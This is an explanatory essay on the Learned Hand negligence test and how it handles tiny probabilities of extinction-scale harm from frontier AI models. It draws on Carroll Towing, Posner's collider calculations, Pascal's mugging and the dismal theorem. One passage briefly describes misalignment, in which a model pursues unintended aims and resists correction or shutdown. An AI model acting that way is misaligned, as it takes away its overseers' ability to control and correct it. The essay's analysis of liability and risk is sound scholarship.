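# The Learned Hand Negligence Test and Low-Probability AI Catastrophe

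## What is the Learned Hand test?

The Learned Hand test is a rule in negligence law for deciding whether someone took enough care. A person who omits a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. The expected loss is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The test is named after Learned Hand, a judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, who put it into algebra in 1947.

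The dangers in Hand's own cases were ordinary, such as a loose barge or a truck on an icy road. Some AI researchers now believe that the most capable AI models could cause the deaths of all or nearly all people, though the probability is small or at least much disputed. Negligence law applies to building or releasing such a model as it does to mooring a barge, so it matters what the test requires when the possible loss is that large. The answer depends heavily on what each of the formula's three terms includes, and the original case best shows what Hand meant by them.

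### The sinking of the Anna C

The formula comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), which arose from an accident in New York Harbor on January 4, 1944. The Conners Marine Company owned a barge, the Anna C, and had chartered it to the Pennsylvania Railroad along with a bargee, the attendant who looks after a barge. The Anna C lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour, and five more barges lay outside it. A tug, the Carroll, came to pull out a barge from the next pier and had to throw off a line that blocked the way. A deckhand and a harbor master boarded the barges, readjusted the ropes that held the Anna C to the pier, and returned to the tug. The tug had backed off about seventy-five feet when the ropes gave way. All six barges drifted downriver until the Anna C hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. The barge tipped over,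 dumped its flour and sank.

Nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee had left twenty-one hours earlier and later made up a story to explain the absence. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept the barge afloat if anyone had told their crews about the leak.

The men who readjusted the ropes were plainly careless. The harder question was whether Conners had also failed to take care of its own barge, because it would then have to bear part of the loss itself. Hand went through more than a dozen earlier decisions about absent attendants, the oldest from 1843, and found no general rule in them. There could be none, he explained, because an owner's duty depends on three things that vary with place and time: the probability that the barge will break away, the gravity of the injury if it does, and the burden of adequate precautions. He then suggested that algebra might make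 the idea clearer. With P for the probability, L for the injury and B for the burden, "liability depends upon whether B is less than L multiplied by P", or:

B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula. He observed that the danger is greater when a storm threatens or when crews are constantly shifting barges in a crowded harbour. But he also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and that an attendant has to go ashore at times. In the short days of January, with wartime traffic at its height, Conners could have expected somebody to do the mooring work hastily and badly. The Second Circuit held only that, in those circumstances, Conners should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. It left open whether anyone had to be there at night. Conners, the tug's owner and the tug's charterer each bore a third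 of the damage from the sinking.

### From the formula to its marginal form

Harvard's teaching essay *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law* gives the example of a homeowner whose chimney throws sparks towards a neighbour's roof. There is a 1% chance that a spark will start a fire, and a fire would do $10,000 of damage, so the expected loss is 0.01 × $10,000, or $100. If a spark-catcher costs $80, less than the expected loss, the homeowner is negligent for not fitting it. If the only device on the market costs $200, leaving it out is not negligent. Because the neighbour bears the loss, the homeowner has no selfish reason to buy even the $80 device, and economists see liability as a way to provide one.

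The probability in the formula is the chance of harm as a reasonable person would have judged it beforehand. Once the roof has burned, a court that looked only at the $10,000 of damage would blame the homeowner for skipping a $9,999 precaution. The burden covers everything someone gives up by taking the precaution, including forgone benefits. For Conners, that meant some of the bargee's freedom as well as wages.

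The spark-catcher removes the danger completely, which few precautions do. Suppose the homeowner can only use fireproof paint. A first coat costs $30 and cuts the expected loss from $100 to $10. A second coat costs another $30 and removes the remaining $10. Together the coats look worthwhile, because they cost $60 and save $100, but the second costs $20 more than it saves. A court that judged the coats together would therefore require both, including the wasteful second coat, while one that judged each coat separately would require only the first.

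The better comparison is therefore between the cost of one precaution and the reduction in expected loss that this precaution brings. Let P₀ be the probability of harm without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it. Without the precaution, the total cost to everyone is P₀ × L. With it, the total is B + P₁ × L. The precaution lowers the total only if B + P₁ × L is less than P₀ × L, which rearranges to:

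B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

The marginal Hand test defines P as the reduction in the probability of harm that a precaution would achieve. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, reads Hand's P this way because reasonable precautions do not generally bring the probability to zero. When a precaution does bring it to zero, using the whole probability gives the same answer. This was roughly true in the Anna C case, where a bargee on board, with the tugs' pumps at hand, would have prevented the sinking, so Hand did not need to distinguish the two versions. When no single measure can eliminate a danger, the choice of version can decide the case, because using the whole probability would credit each modest safeguard with preventing the entire expected loss.

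The size of the reduction also depends on what other people do. *The Hand Rule And United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2002) gives an example with a 10% chance of a $1,000 loss. The injurer can prevent the accident entirely for $60, and the victim can halve its probability for $40. If neither acts, both seem negligent, because the injurer could have spent $60 to avoid $100 of expected loss, and the victim $40 to avoid $50. But if the victim has already spent the $40, the injurer would be spending $60 to avoid only $50. The usual solution is to judge each party on the assumption that the other behaves efficiently. The cheapest arrangement overall is for the injurer to spend $60 and the victim nothing, so only the injurer is negligent.

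That solution goes back to Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*. A year earlier, Richard Posner had argued in *A Theory of Negligence* that Hand's formula expressed an economic logic already implicit in what courts did. In the standard model that followed, people can adjust their care in small steps. If x is spending on care and p(x) is the probability of harm that remains, the total cost is x + p(x)L. This is lowest where −p′(x)L = 1, the point at which one more dollar of care saves one dollar of expected loss. Anyone who spends less than that is negligent. Grady (1983), in *A New Positive Economic Theory of Negligence*, noted that Posner and the economist William Landes had come to prefer Brown's account of breach to Posner's original one. Landes and Posner (1987), in *The Economic Structure of Tort Law*, extended the approach to the whole law of accidents and intentional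 wrongs, which they explained as a system for allocating resources to safety efficiently.

### The test within a negligence claim

A plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm is of a kind courts compensate. California's jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), condenses these elements into negligence, harm, and proof that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm.

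The Hand test concerns only breach. According to *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a student outline from Lewis & Clark Law School, the lawyer estimates the severity and probability of the harm that the defendant's conduct threatened, proposes what a reasonable person would have done instead, and assesses the burden of that untaken precaution. The plaintiff chooses which precaution to propose and, as Grady points out, may propose several, each raising a separate question of whether it would have prevented the accident.

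Courts judge breach by looking forward from the moment before the accident and causation by looking back from the moment after it, so they can find one without the other. In the Anna C case, the bargee's absence was a breach, but Conners still recovered in full for the damage from hitting the tanker, because Hand saw no reason to think that the men adjusting the ropes would have listened to a bargee's protest. A defendant can likewise fail the Hand test and owe nothing for a particular injury. A defendant who passes it also owes nothing in negligence, however terrible the result. The victim of a reasonable risk would recover only under strict liability, where a person pays for harm regardless of the care taken.

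### How far courts use it

American courts have no general obligation to apply the formula. The nearest thing to an official endorsement is section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Judges often follow a Restatement, though it does not bind them. Section 3, which Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reprints, defines negligence as a lack of reasonable care under all the circumstances. Its primary factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, the foreseeable severity of that harm, and the burden of precautions to eliminate or reduce the risk. These are Hand's three terms in words. Zipursky (2009) observes that "foreseeable" qualifies both the likelihood and the severity. A danger that no reasonable person could have recognised in advance therefore does not count against the defendant,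 however large it is. Section 3 does not require courts to multiply likelihood by severity, and the word "primary" leaves room for other considerations.

Jurors receive less detailed instructions than the Hand test. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025) defines negligence as the failure to use reasonable care and directs jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. It contains no formula and does not mention the cost of precautions.

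Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, searched judicial opinions for the test and found little of it. Between 1947 and July 2002, the US Supreme Court cited Carroll Towing once, federal appeals courts 57 times and state courts 49 times. Of the 57 appeals court citations, 25 came from the Seventh Circuit, almost all by Posner or Frank Easterbrook, a colleague with similar views. Wright is a leading critic of cost-benefit balancing in negligence, but his count is good evidence that judges seldom use the algebra. It is weaker evidence about whether they balance at all, since a judge can compare a danger with the burden of avoiding it without citing Carroll Towing. Weil, who also criticises the formula, reports that many lawyers and judges accept some loose approximation of it as the ideal. The three factors are probably widely accepted, while multiplying two of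 them and comparing the product with the third is one influential way of combining them.

Hand himself doubted that the factors in his formula could be quantified. Hand (1949), in *Moisan v. Loftus*, dealt with a passenger hurt when a truck skidded on a frozen stretch of road beside Lake Champlain. Under Vermont law the passenger could recover only for "gross" negligence. Hand restated the formula as C = P × D, where C is the care required, P the probability of injury, and D the possible injuries. He wrote that care was the only factor anyone could ever estimate in figures, and often nobody could estimate even that. The possible injuries varied too much for an approximate figure. Statistics might in theory supply the probability, but they were never available, and the probability also changed with the severity of the injury. He called all attempts to quantify the factors "illusory", and useful,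 if at all, only for directing attention to whichever factor might decide the case. In *Moisan* he concentrated on the probability, thought the chance of the truck leaving the road was slight, and upheld the judgment for the driver.

Wright treats this opinion as the point at which Hand essentially abandoned the test, which he had mentioned in eleven opinions since 1938 and did not return to afterwards. But Hand (1940), in *Conway v. O'Brien*, had already named the three factors and called them practically impossible to quantify, seven years before the Anna C reached the Second Circuit. It therefore seems more likely that Hand never meant the algebra as a calculation. His remark about severity is particularly relevant to AI because a model's chance of causing some injury differs from its chance of killing everyone, so a court cannot use one figure for P for every loss.

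### Frontier models and the law that applies to them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains how these models differ from earlier ones. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Until recently, the commercially important models were narrow, so one that could drive a car could not also diagnose a disease. Developers now train a model on enormous amounts of data, including much of the text on the internet, and then improve its abilities with further training. The resulting models can write software, do research, and increasingly work as agents that form and carry out complex plans.

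The two main fears of AI catastrophe are misuse and misalignment. In misuse, people use a model to do enormous damage, such as designing a pathogen or disabling essential infrastructure. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's statement that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The same skill can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. In misalignment, a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and, if it is capable enough, resists correction or shutdown. Misuse involves a human wrongdoer who stands between the developer and the victims, while misalignment may not. The worst outcome of either is extinction-scale harm, the death of all or nearly all people. In *The Black Hole Case*, a 2009 article about lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, Johnson listed artificially intelligent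 machines among the threats that might bring a real doomsday case before a judge.

Negligence is the tort rule most likely to apply to an AI developer. The common law of torts covers new technologies without waiting for a legislature, and Ramakrishnan considers the regulation of model development before any harm occurs too weak, for now, to replace it. The other tort rules that might apply all require a court to settle a question of classification first. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would apply only if a court put AI development in that category. Products liability fits awkwardly when a company gives a model's files away or uses the model only internally. Vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for an employee's wrongs, would require a court to treat software as something like an employee. A negligence claim can start from the ordinary rule that people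 whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury must take reasonable care.

State and federal courts have begun to hear the first substantial group of tort suits over AI models, and some plaintiffs allege that chatbots contributed to suicides. Developers in these cases can expect to argue over specific precautions they did not take, such as adding a safeguard or running a test. Lawyers disagree about whether the decision to release the model can itself be the breach.

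## What happens when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous loss?

Hand's formula puts no upper limit on the loss, but the facts of his own cases did, because a barge and its flour have a limited value. If the loss is the death of everyone alive, P × L can be very large even when P is almost zero, and a small disagreement about P can change the verdict. Johnson showed how badly this can go wrong, using the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

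### An infinite loss

Johnson first assumed that the loss of the Earth is infinite, since no price would be worth accepting for it. For the probability he relied on the physicists Giddings and Mangano, who had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Those words could mean a probability of zero. They could equally mean something minute, such as one in a trillion. The expected loss is then one of these:

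0 × ∞ = 0

0.000000000001 × ∞ = ∞

On the first reading the collider carries no cost in risk, and nobody needs to ask what good it does. On the second, no benefit could justify running it. (Strictly, 0 × ∞ has no fixed value in arithmetic, but an event that cannot happen adds nothing to an expected loss.)

An infinite loss also makes it impossible to compare precautions. If a safeguard lowers the chance of extinction from one in a thousand to one in a million, the total cost is still infinite, so comparing the totals with and without the safeguard cannot show that it helps. The marginal Hand test agrees with this method for any finite loss, but for an infinite loss it has the opposite defect, requiring every precaution that lowers the probability at all, whatever the price.

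There is still good reason to reject the assumption of an infinite loss. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, points out that people accept some risk of death for the sake of other things they value. They could not do so if they regarded their own deaths as infinitely bad, and it is hard to see why finite losses across a finite population should add up to an infinite one.

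### Posner's collider calculation

Posner had already tried a finite figure in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), for an older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The worry there was about strangelets, hypothetical particles containing strange quarks. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, explains that a stable, negatively charged strangelet would fuse with nearby nuclei and grow. If it stayed stable as it grew, it could reduce the Earth to a sphere about 100 metres across. Physicists believed each of these conditions highly unlikely.

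Posner valued a life at $50,000 and multiplied that by a world population of six billion to get $300 trillion. He doubled this to $600 trillion as a rough allowance for people not yet born. Discounting, which gives less weight to later losses, reduced the total to $500 trillion. He put the probability of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year, or 1 in a million over the collider's ten-year life. The expected loss was therefore $500 million.

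He set this against the collider's other costs and benefits. Construction and operation came to $1.7 billion. Posner guessed that the research was worth $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion over ten years after discounting. In billions of dollars, the result was:

2.1 − 1.7 − 0.5 = −0.1

The collider would have produced a gain of $400 million if it were perfectly safe, but including the risk of extinction turned this into an expected loss of $100 million. Posner suggested that the experiment might not be worth running.

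Posner admitted that he had plucked the $250 million "out of the air", so Johnson used a different number. He raised the research benefit to $350 million a year and lowered the value of a life to $35,000. By his arithmetic, the benefit came to $3.0 billion, the cost of extinction to about $180 trillion, and the collider's gain to $1.1 billion. Johnson seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future lives. With the doubling, extinction would cost about $350 trillion and the gain would be about $950 million, which does not affect his point.

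Most of the change in Johnson's rerun comes from the research benefit, which has nothing to do with extinction. But the other inputs are just as uncertain. Scientists at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, tried to calculate upper limits on the probability, partly by reasoning that cosmic rays have not destroyed the Moon. According to Parson, CERN's limit was 1 in 500 million a year. Brookhaven's was 1 in 500,000, with alternatives of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 billion under different assumptions. Posner got his figure of 1 in 10 million himself, by interpolating between the two teams' work. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

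| Inputs | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Posner's own | $500 million | −$100 million |
| Johnson's rerun | $180 million | +$1.1 billion |
| Posner's, with CERN's limit of 1 in 500 million a year | $10 million | +$390 million |
| Posner's, with Brookhaven's highest limit of 1 in 50,000 a year | $100 billion | −$100 billion |
| Posner's, with $5 million a life | $50 billion | −$50 billion |

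Johnson concluded that cost-benefit analysis is of little help in such a case. That seems right when the cost of the precaution is close to the expected loss, as it was in Posner's version, because anyone can reverse the answer by adjusting a guess. It is less convincing when one is thousands of times larger than the other. If a precaution costs a thousand times the expected loss, or a thousandth of it, a modest change in the value of a life would not change the answer.

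### The $50,000 life

The last row of the table uses a more conventional value of life. Economists estimate such values from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and the studies Posner relied on suggested about $5 million. He divided this by a hundred because people respond differently to risks of different sizes. Someone might accept $5,000 for a 1 in 1,000 risk of death but refuse any sum for a 50% risk. The price per unit of risk therefore rises steeply when the risk is large. Posner reasoned that it might also fall steeply when the risk is very small, to the point where people would ask for nothing.

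Johnson objected that a life is not worth less because its loss is improbable. If a peach has a one in a billion chance of carrying lethal bacteria, a person who dies from eating it loses as much as someone who dies after taking a far greater risk. People may well demand too little compensation for bearing tiny risks, but Johnson considered this a mistake in their reasoning, and one advantage of cost-benefit analysis is that it can correct such mistakes.

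Parson found Posner's reduction equally unpersuasive. Even with a constant value of $5 million, a person would pay only $5 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk, because the payment already falls in proportion to the probability. Posner's adjustment lowers the payment again, to five cents, and so counts the disaster's improbability twice, once in P and once in L.

The adjustment also leads Posner to put the cost of an asteroid that kills a quarter of humanity at five times the cost of one that kills everyone. He applied the lower value of life only to probabilities below one in a million. A ten-kilometre asteroid, which would kill everyone, falls below that threshold, and he put the loss at $600 trillion. A two-kilometre asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people is more likely, so he valued each of those lives at $2 million, for a total of $3 quadrillion. But he made the $600 trillion estimate deliberately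 low, and a precaution that is worthwhile at a low estimate of the loss is also worthwhile at a higher one.

### The break-even reduction

Posner also used what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis to handle an uncertain probability. He divided the amount people already spend each year to avoid a danger by the loss it would cause. The result is the annual probability at which this spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability seems much higher, people are probably spending too little.

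At the time, the United States spent about $4 million a year on tracking dangerous asteroids. Dividing that by a loss of $3 quadrillion gives the annual probability of a two-kilometre strike implied by the spending, about 1 in 750 million. The scientific estimate was about 1 in 250,000, roughly three thousand times higher. The conclusion that governments should spend more would hold even if the value assigned to a life were far off.

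The same division works for a single precaution. Dividing both sides of the marginal Hand test, B < (P₀ − P₁) × L, by L gives:

P₀ − P₁ > B / L

Dividing the cost of a precaution by the loss it guards against gives the break-even reduction, the smallest cut in the probability of harm that justifies the precaution. Suppose a safety test for a frontier model would cost $60 million. With a loss of $600 trillion, the break-even reduction is 1 in 10 million. If each life is worth $5 million and only the six billion people in Posner's example count, the loss is $30 quadrillion and the break-even reduction is 1 in 500 million. The developer would then be negligent for omitting the test if it would have lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 500 million.

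This is more useful to a court than Posner's original version. Parson describes the inverse method as a variant of the Hand rule that compares total spending with total risk, without measuring what extra spending would achieve. The right amount to spend on reducing a danger is zero if nothing can reduce it, however large the expected loss, and may be far below the expected loss if a cheap measure would remove the danger entirely.

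Parson uses a simple formula to show how large the error can be. In it, E is spending on prevention and the remaining probability is P = k / Eᵃ, where k is a constant and a measures how well spending works. Total cost, E + P × L, is lowest when E = a × P × L, so Posner's ratio E / L matches the real probability only when a is 1. If a is 0.1, so that 10% more spending lowers the probability by only about 1%, the best level of spending is a tenth of what the inverse method recommends.

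The break-even reduction avoids this mistake because it concerns the change a particular precaution makes. A plaintiff would still need evidence that the test lowers the probability by at least 1 in 10 million, and a test that could not have altered the developer's decision would not lower it at all.

### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers have found another problem, which would remain even if everyone knew the numbers exactly. Kosonen illustrates it with charities in *Expected Value Fanaticism*. One charity will certainly save one life. Another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, which is ten on average, and many people would accept that it is the better choice. But a charity with a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also saves ten on average, as does one with a 10⁻²⁶ probability of saving 10²⁷ people. Someone who always maximises expected value must let one person die to support the last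 charity, although it will almost certainly save no one. Decision theorists use the term "fanaticism" for this willingness to give up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

In a well-known version of this problem, Pascal's mugging, a mugger without a weapon promises the victim an immense reward in return for his wallet. The victim thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, its expected value still exceeds the value of the wallet. Phillips-Robins uses the name for the equivalent argument in public policy, in which suggesting that an action could cause human extinction is enough to stop it. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff in a negligence case could defeat any defendant by alleging a sufficiently terrible outcome.

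Rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. This seems a good trade, as does the next, which gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999². Each exchange multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but with a probability below 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

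Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond. The first, which they call "reckless", is to accept the whole series of exchanges and give up a certain good for almost no chance of a greater one. The second, "timid" response is to refuse some exchange along the way, on the view that no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same choice arises with harms. Someone who is reckless about harms would accept a terrible loss for certain to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one. Beckstead and Thomas think that their arguments against timidity are, if anything, stronger for harms than for benefits.

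The Hand formula is reckless in this sense only if the loss can grow without limit. With a fixed loss of $600 trillion, a one in a trillion chance of extinction has an expected loss of $600, and a chance of 10⁻²⁶ has an expected loss of far less than a cent. A mugger could therefore get little from a court that used this figure. But Johnson also calculated a loss of $3.87 septillion by counting every year of human life until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. With that figure, a one in a trillion chance has an expected loss of almost $4 trillion. How fanatical the test becomes therefore depends mainly on whether L includes future generations.

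Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the case for preventing catastrophes does not need to rely on the value of the far future. An argument based on that value implies that governments should reduce the risk of extinction even if doing so requires extreme sacrifices from people now alive. Standard cost-benefit analysis does not imply this and, in their view, still supports spending much more on prevention than governments do.

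Phillips-Robins offers another defence against muggers, which is to discount surprising estimates. Most policies have modest effects, so a calculation that credits one of them with saving billions of lives probably contains a mistake. The larger the claimed effect, the less weight the calculation deserves. On some models, this weight falls so quickly that more extravagant claims have lower expected value. This is a good answer to a plaintiff who merely asserts that a product might end the world. It is weaker against a danger that specialists take seriously and can describe in detail, because their evidence supports the claim independently of its size.

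### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends doing so however large the possible gain or loss. A developer following this rule could ignore the chance that a model causes extinction if that chance were below some threshold, say one in a million. The rule would not help if the probability were above the threshold, and whether it is for AI is disputed.

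Posner put a low value on lives at small risk, but he rejected the idea that improbable disasters do not matter. In Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, he considered a tsunami that kills 250,000 people about once a century. That averages 2,500 deaths a year, which can justify a warning system even though a tsunami is unlikely in any given year. But the annual probability in his example is 1%, well above any threshold that Monton's view would need, so the example is a stronger argument against carelessly neglecting rare events than against ignoring probabilities below a minute cut-off.

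A more serious difficulty is where to put the threshold. If it were one in a million, a chance of one in 999,999 would count in full while a chance of one in 1,000,001 would be ignored. Phillips-Robins notes that the acceptable level probably varies with the danger, so that a 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear plant might be tolerable when a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. But setting the threshold by comparing probabilities with consequences requires the same calculation that the threshold was supposed to replace.

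The result also depends on how people describe the danger. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that this is unavoidable for any rule that ignores improbable possibilities. If a model could cause extinction in a hundred separate ways, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million, each falls below a threshold of 1 in a million. Their combined probability is 1 in 20,000, fifty times the threshold. A defendant would therefore list the hundred ways separately, while a plaintiff would group them as a single risk of extinction.

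Small risks also add up over repeated actions. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses the example of seat belts, which people wear to reduce their overall risk across many journeys. A driver who rounded the risk of each journey down to zero would never wear one. Similarly, a thousand releases that each carried a 1 in 2 million chance of causing extinction would together carry a chance of about 1 in 2,000. If the risk of each release were rounded down to zero, no developer would have to take any precaution against extinction.

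Beckstead and Thomas describe a repair they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and gives almost no weight to those at either extreme. An outcome falls in the bad extreme if the probability of something at least that bad is below the threshold. The hundred routes to extinction are equally bad, so their probabilities now count together. The repair does not solve the problem of repeated releases, and Beckstead and Thomas think it leads to an especially implausible kind of timidity. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule, including this one, either still gives fanatical verdicts or leads to circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not help.

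Even Kosonen, who has explored the most defensible forms of the rule, does not think it makes extreme risks irrelevant. According to a published *Summary* of Kosonen's paper on tiny probabilities and the far future, ignoring small probabilities protects against Pascal's mugging but does not defeat the case for protecting the far future. For a court, a threshold is probably best understood as a practical limit on which claims deserve a trial, because it has too many counterexamples to serve as a theory of which risks matter.

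### The dismal theorem

In Johnson's example the expected loss was infinite because he assumed an infinite loss. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, showed that the expected loss can be infinite even when every possible loss is finite. He called this result the dismal theorem and applied it to climate change.

The theorem combines two assumptions. One is that losing a given amount hurts people more when they have less left. In one standard formula, harm is proportional to 1 divided by the share of consumption that remains. If a disaster leaves people with a tenth of what they now consume, the harm is 10. If it leaves a hundredth, the harm is 100, and so on without limit. The other assumption concerns how quickly worse disasters become less likely. Let the first disaster have a probability of 1 in 100, and let each worse one be a hundred times less likely than the one before. The expected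 harm is:

0.01 × 10 + 0.0001 × 100 + 0.000001 × 1,000 + … = 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + … ≈ 0.11

Now let each worse disaster be only ten times less likely:

0.01 × 10 + 0.001 × 100 + 0.0001 × 1,000 + … = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + … = ∞

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes remain fairly likely. Phillips-Robins gives the example of climate change. Scientists put a 90% chance on warming of between two and five degrees if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than five degrees. A thin tail would mean little chance of more than six degrees, while a fat one would mean more than a 1% chance of over ten. Data on moderate warming cannot show which is correct. With a fat enough tail, the calculation implies that society should give up almost all its income to avoid the danger.

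William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that this proves too much. Econlib reproduces a summary of the reply from Ronald Bailey's book *The End of Doom*. By Nordhaus's calculation, the theorem implies that the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a 1 in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike. Dividing the payment by the probability shows how large the loss would have to be:

$10 trillion ÷ (1 / 100 billion) = $10²⁴

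That is a septillion dollars. With Posner's $600 trillion, removing the same chance would be worth only $6,000. Bailey adds in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* that humanity spends perhaps $4 million a year on asteroids. This is good evidence that people do not have the unlimited aversion to risk that the theorem assumes, but poor evidence that they spend the right amount, since Posner used the same $4 million to show that they spend too little.

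Nordhaus also argued that people would have time to change course. In his economic model of the climate, he defined a catastrophe as a fall of at least half in average consumption. This happened only when temperature was extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide, damage rose sharply beyond three degrees, and nobody acted to limit warming. Even with every setting at an extreme value, humanity had eighty years to eliminate its emissions. This is a strong reply for a danger that develops over decades, but it applies to AI only if people would have enough warning of a dangerous AI system to correct their mistake.

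A simpler answer is that harm has a limit, because human consumption cannot fall any further once everyone is dead. Phillips-Robins accepts this but points out that the expected loss then depends heavily on where the limit is. For the Hand test, the limit is the value a court puts on extinction. With that value set, the expected loss is finite again, and every precaution has a break-even reduction, meaning the drop in the probability of extinction at which the precaution's burden equals the expected loss it prevents.

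*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that, even when losses are finite, preventing each of several catastrophes may be worth its cost while preventing all of them may not be. If there were twelve such threats and each cost a tenth of the world's income to remove, any one might be worth removing, but removing all twelve would cost more than the world's income. A government can choose among them, but a court hearing a negligence claim considers one defendant and the precautions that one plaintiff proposes, so it could approve each demand in turn without noticing that the total was unaffordable.

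## How have courts treated small chances of very great harm?

English and American judges have long had to decide how improbable a danger must be before a careful person may ignore it, and they have seldom done so by multiplying the probability of harm by the size of the loss. The leading cases involve a cricket ball, an oil spill and a drum of gasoline, and judges have drawn different rules from them. These rules mostly lead to the same result for ordinary accidents, but they lead to very different results when the possible loss is everyone's death.

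### A cricket ball in Beckenham Road

On August 9, 1947, a ball from the neighbouring cricket ground hit Bessie Stone as she stood in the road outside her house in Lancashire. She sued the club's committee and members for failing to keep balls inside the ground. She lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in *Bolton v Stone* (1951).

The club had played there since about 1864. Its fence was seven feet high, but the ground sloped upwards, so the top was about seventeen feet above the pitch. The ball crossed the fence 78 yards from the batsman and hit Stone at just under 100 yards. Two people who had been members for more than thirty years said they had never seen such a hit there. Lord Porter, one of the five judges, thought the evidence showed that six balls had reached the road in 38 years.

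Lord Porter accepted that the club knew a ball might leave the ground and hit someone. But if a bare possibility of injury were enough for negligence, nobody could safely drive a car. Injury had to be probable enough for a reasonable man to anticipate it, and the trial judge had been entitled to find that this injury was not probable enough.

Lord Reid reached the same result by different reasoning, which the High Court of Justice's *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020) quotes at length. He agreed that the injury was foreseeable, but reasoned that if foreseeability alone settled the matter, it would make no difference whether the road was the busiest street or the quietest country lane. He asked whether the risk was so small that a reasonable man, thinking only of safety, would have felt justified in doing nothing. He thought the case was close to the borderline and would have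 decided for Stone if the risk had been more than "extremely small".

In *Bolton*, Lord Reid considered the probability of injury (P) and how serious it might be (L), but not how difficult it would be to prevent (B). He thought that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

### Oil in Sydney Harbour

Fifteen years later Lord Reid made the burden of precautions relevant again when he gave the Privy Council's judgment in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, reported in 1967. The Privy Council, a London court, still heard appeals from Australia then. In October 1951 the engineers of a ship called the Wagon Mound had carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil overflow into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work, took advice,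 and started it again. Two days after the spill, a piece of hot metal probably fell on something flammable floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged two ships under repair.

Furnace oil is very hard to light on open water. The trial judge found that the ship's officers would have regarded a fire as possible only in very exceptional circumstances, and concluded that it was not reasonably foreseeable. The Privy Council disagreed. It held that a reasonable man may ignore a danger so far-fetched that it would never influence him, but if a danger is real but very small, as in *Bolton*, he may neglect it only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The ship's engineer had no such reason, because discharging the oil was an offence and wasted money, and he could easily have stopped it.

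Hand's formula would probably give both results. In Sydney the burden was zero or even negative, so the expected loss from any real chance of fire exceeded it. Lord Reid remarked that a mathematician would have expected an injury like Stone's only once in so many thousand years. If that meant once in 5,000 years, and the injury was worth £10,000, the expected loss was £2 a year, less than the cost of almost any fence. *Bolton* cannot show whether judges should balance or apply a cut-off, because the club wins under either approach. With the same annual chance of 1 in 5,000 and the $600 trillion that Posner put on extinction, the expected loss is $120 billion a year. A judge with a fixed cut-off might still excuse the defendant, while one who applied the Hand test would require almost any effective precaution.

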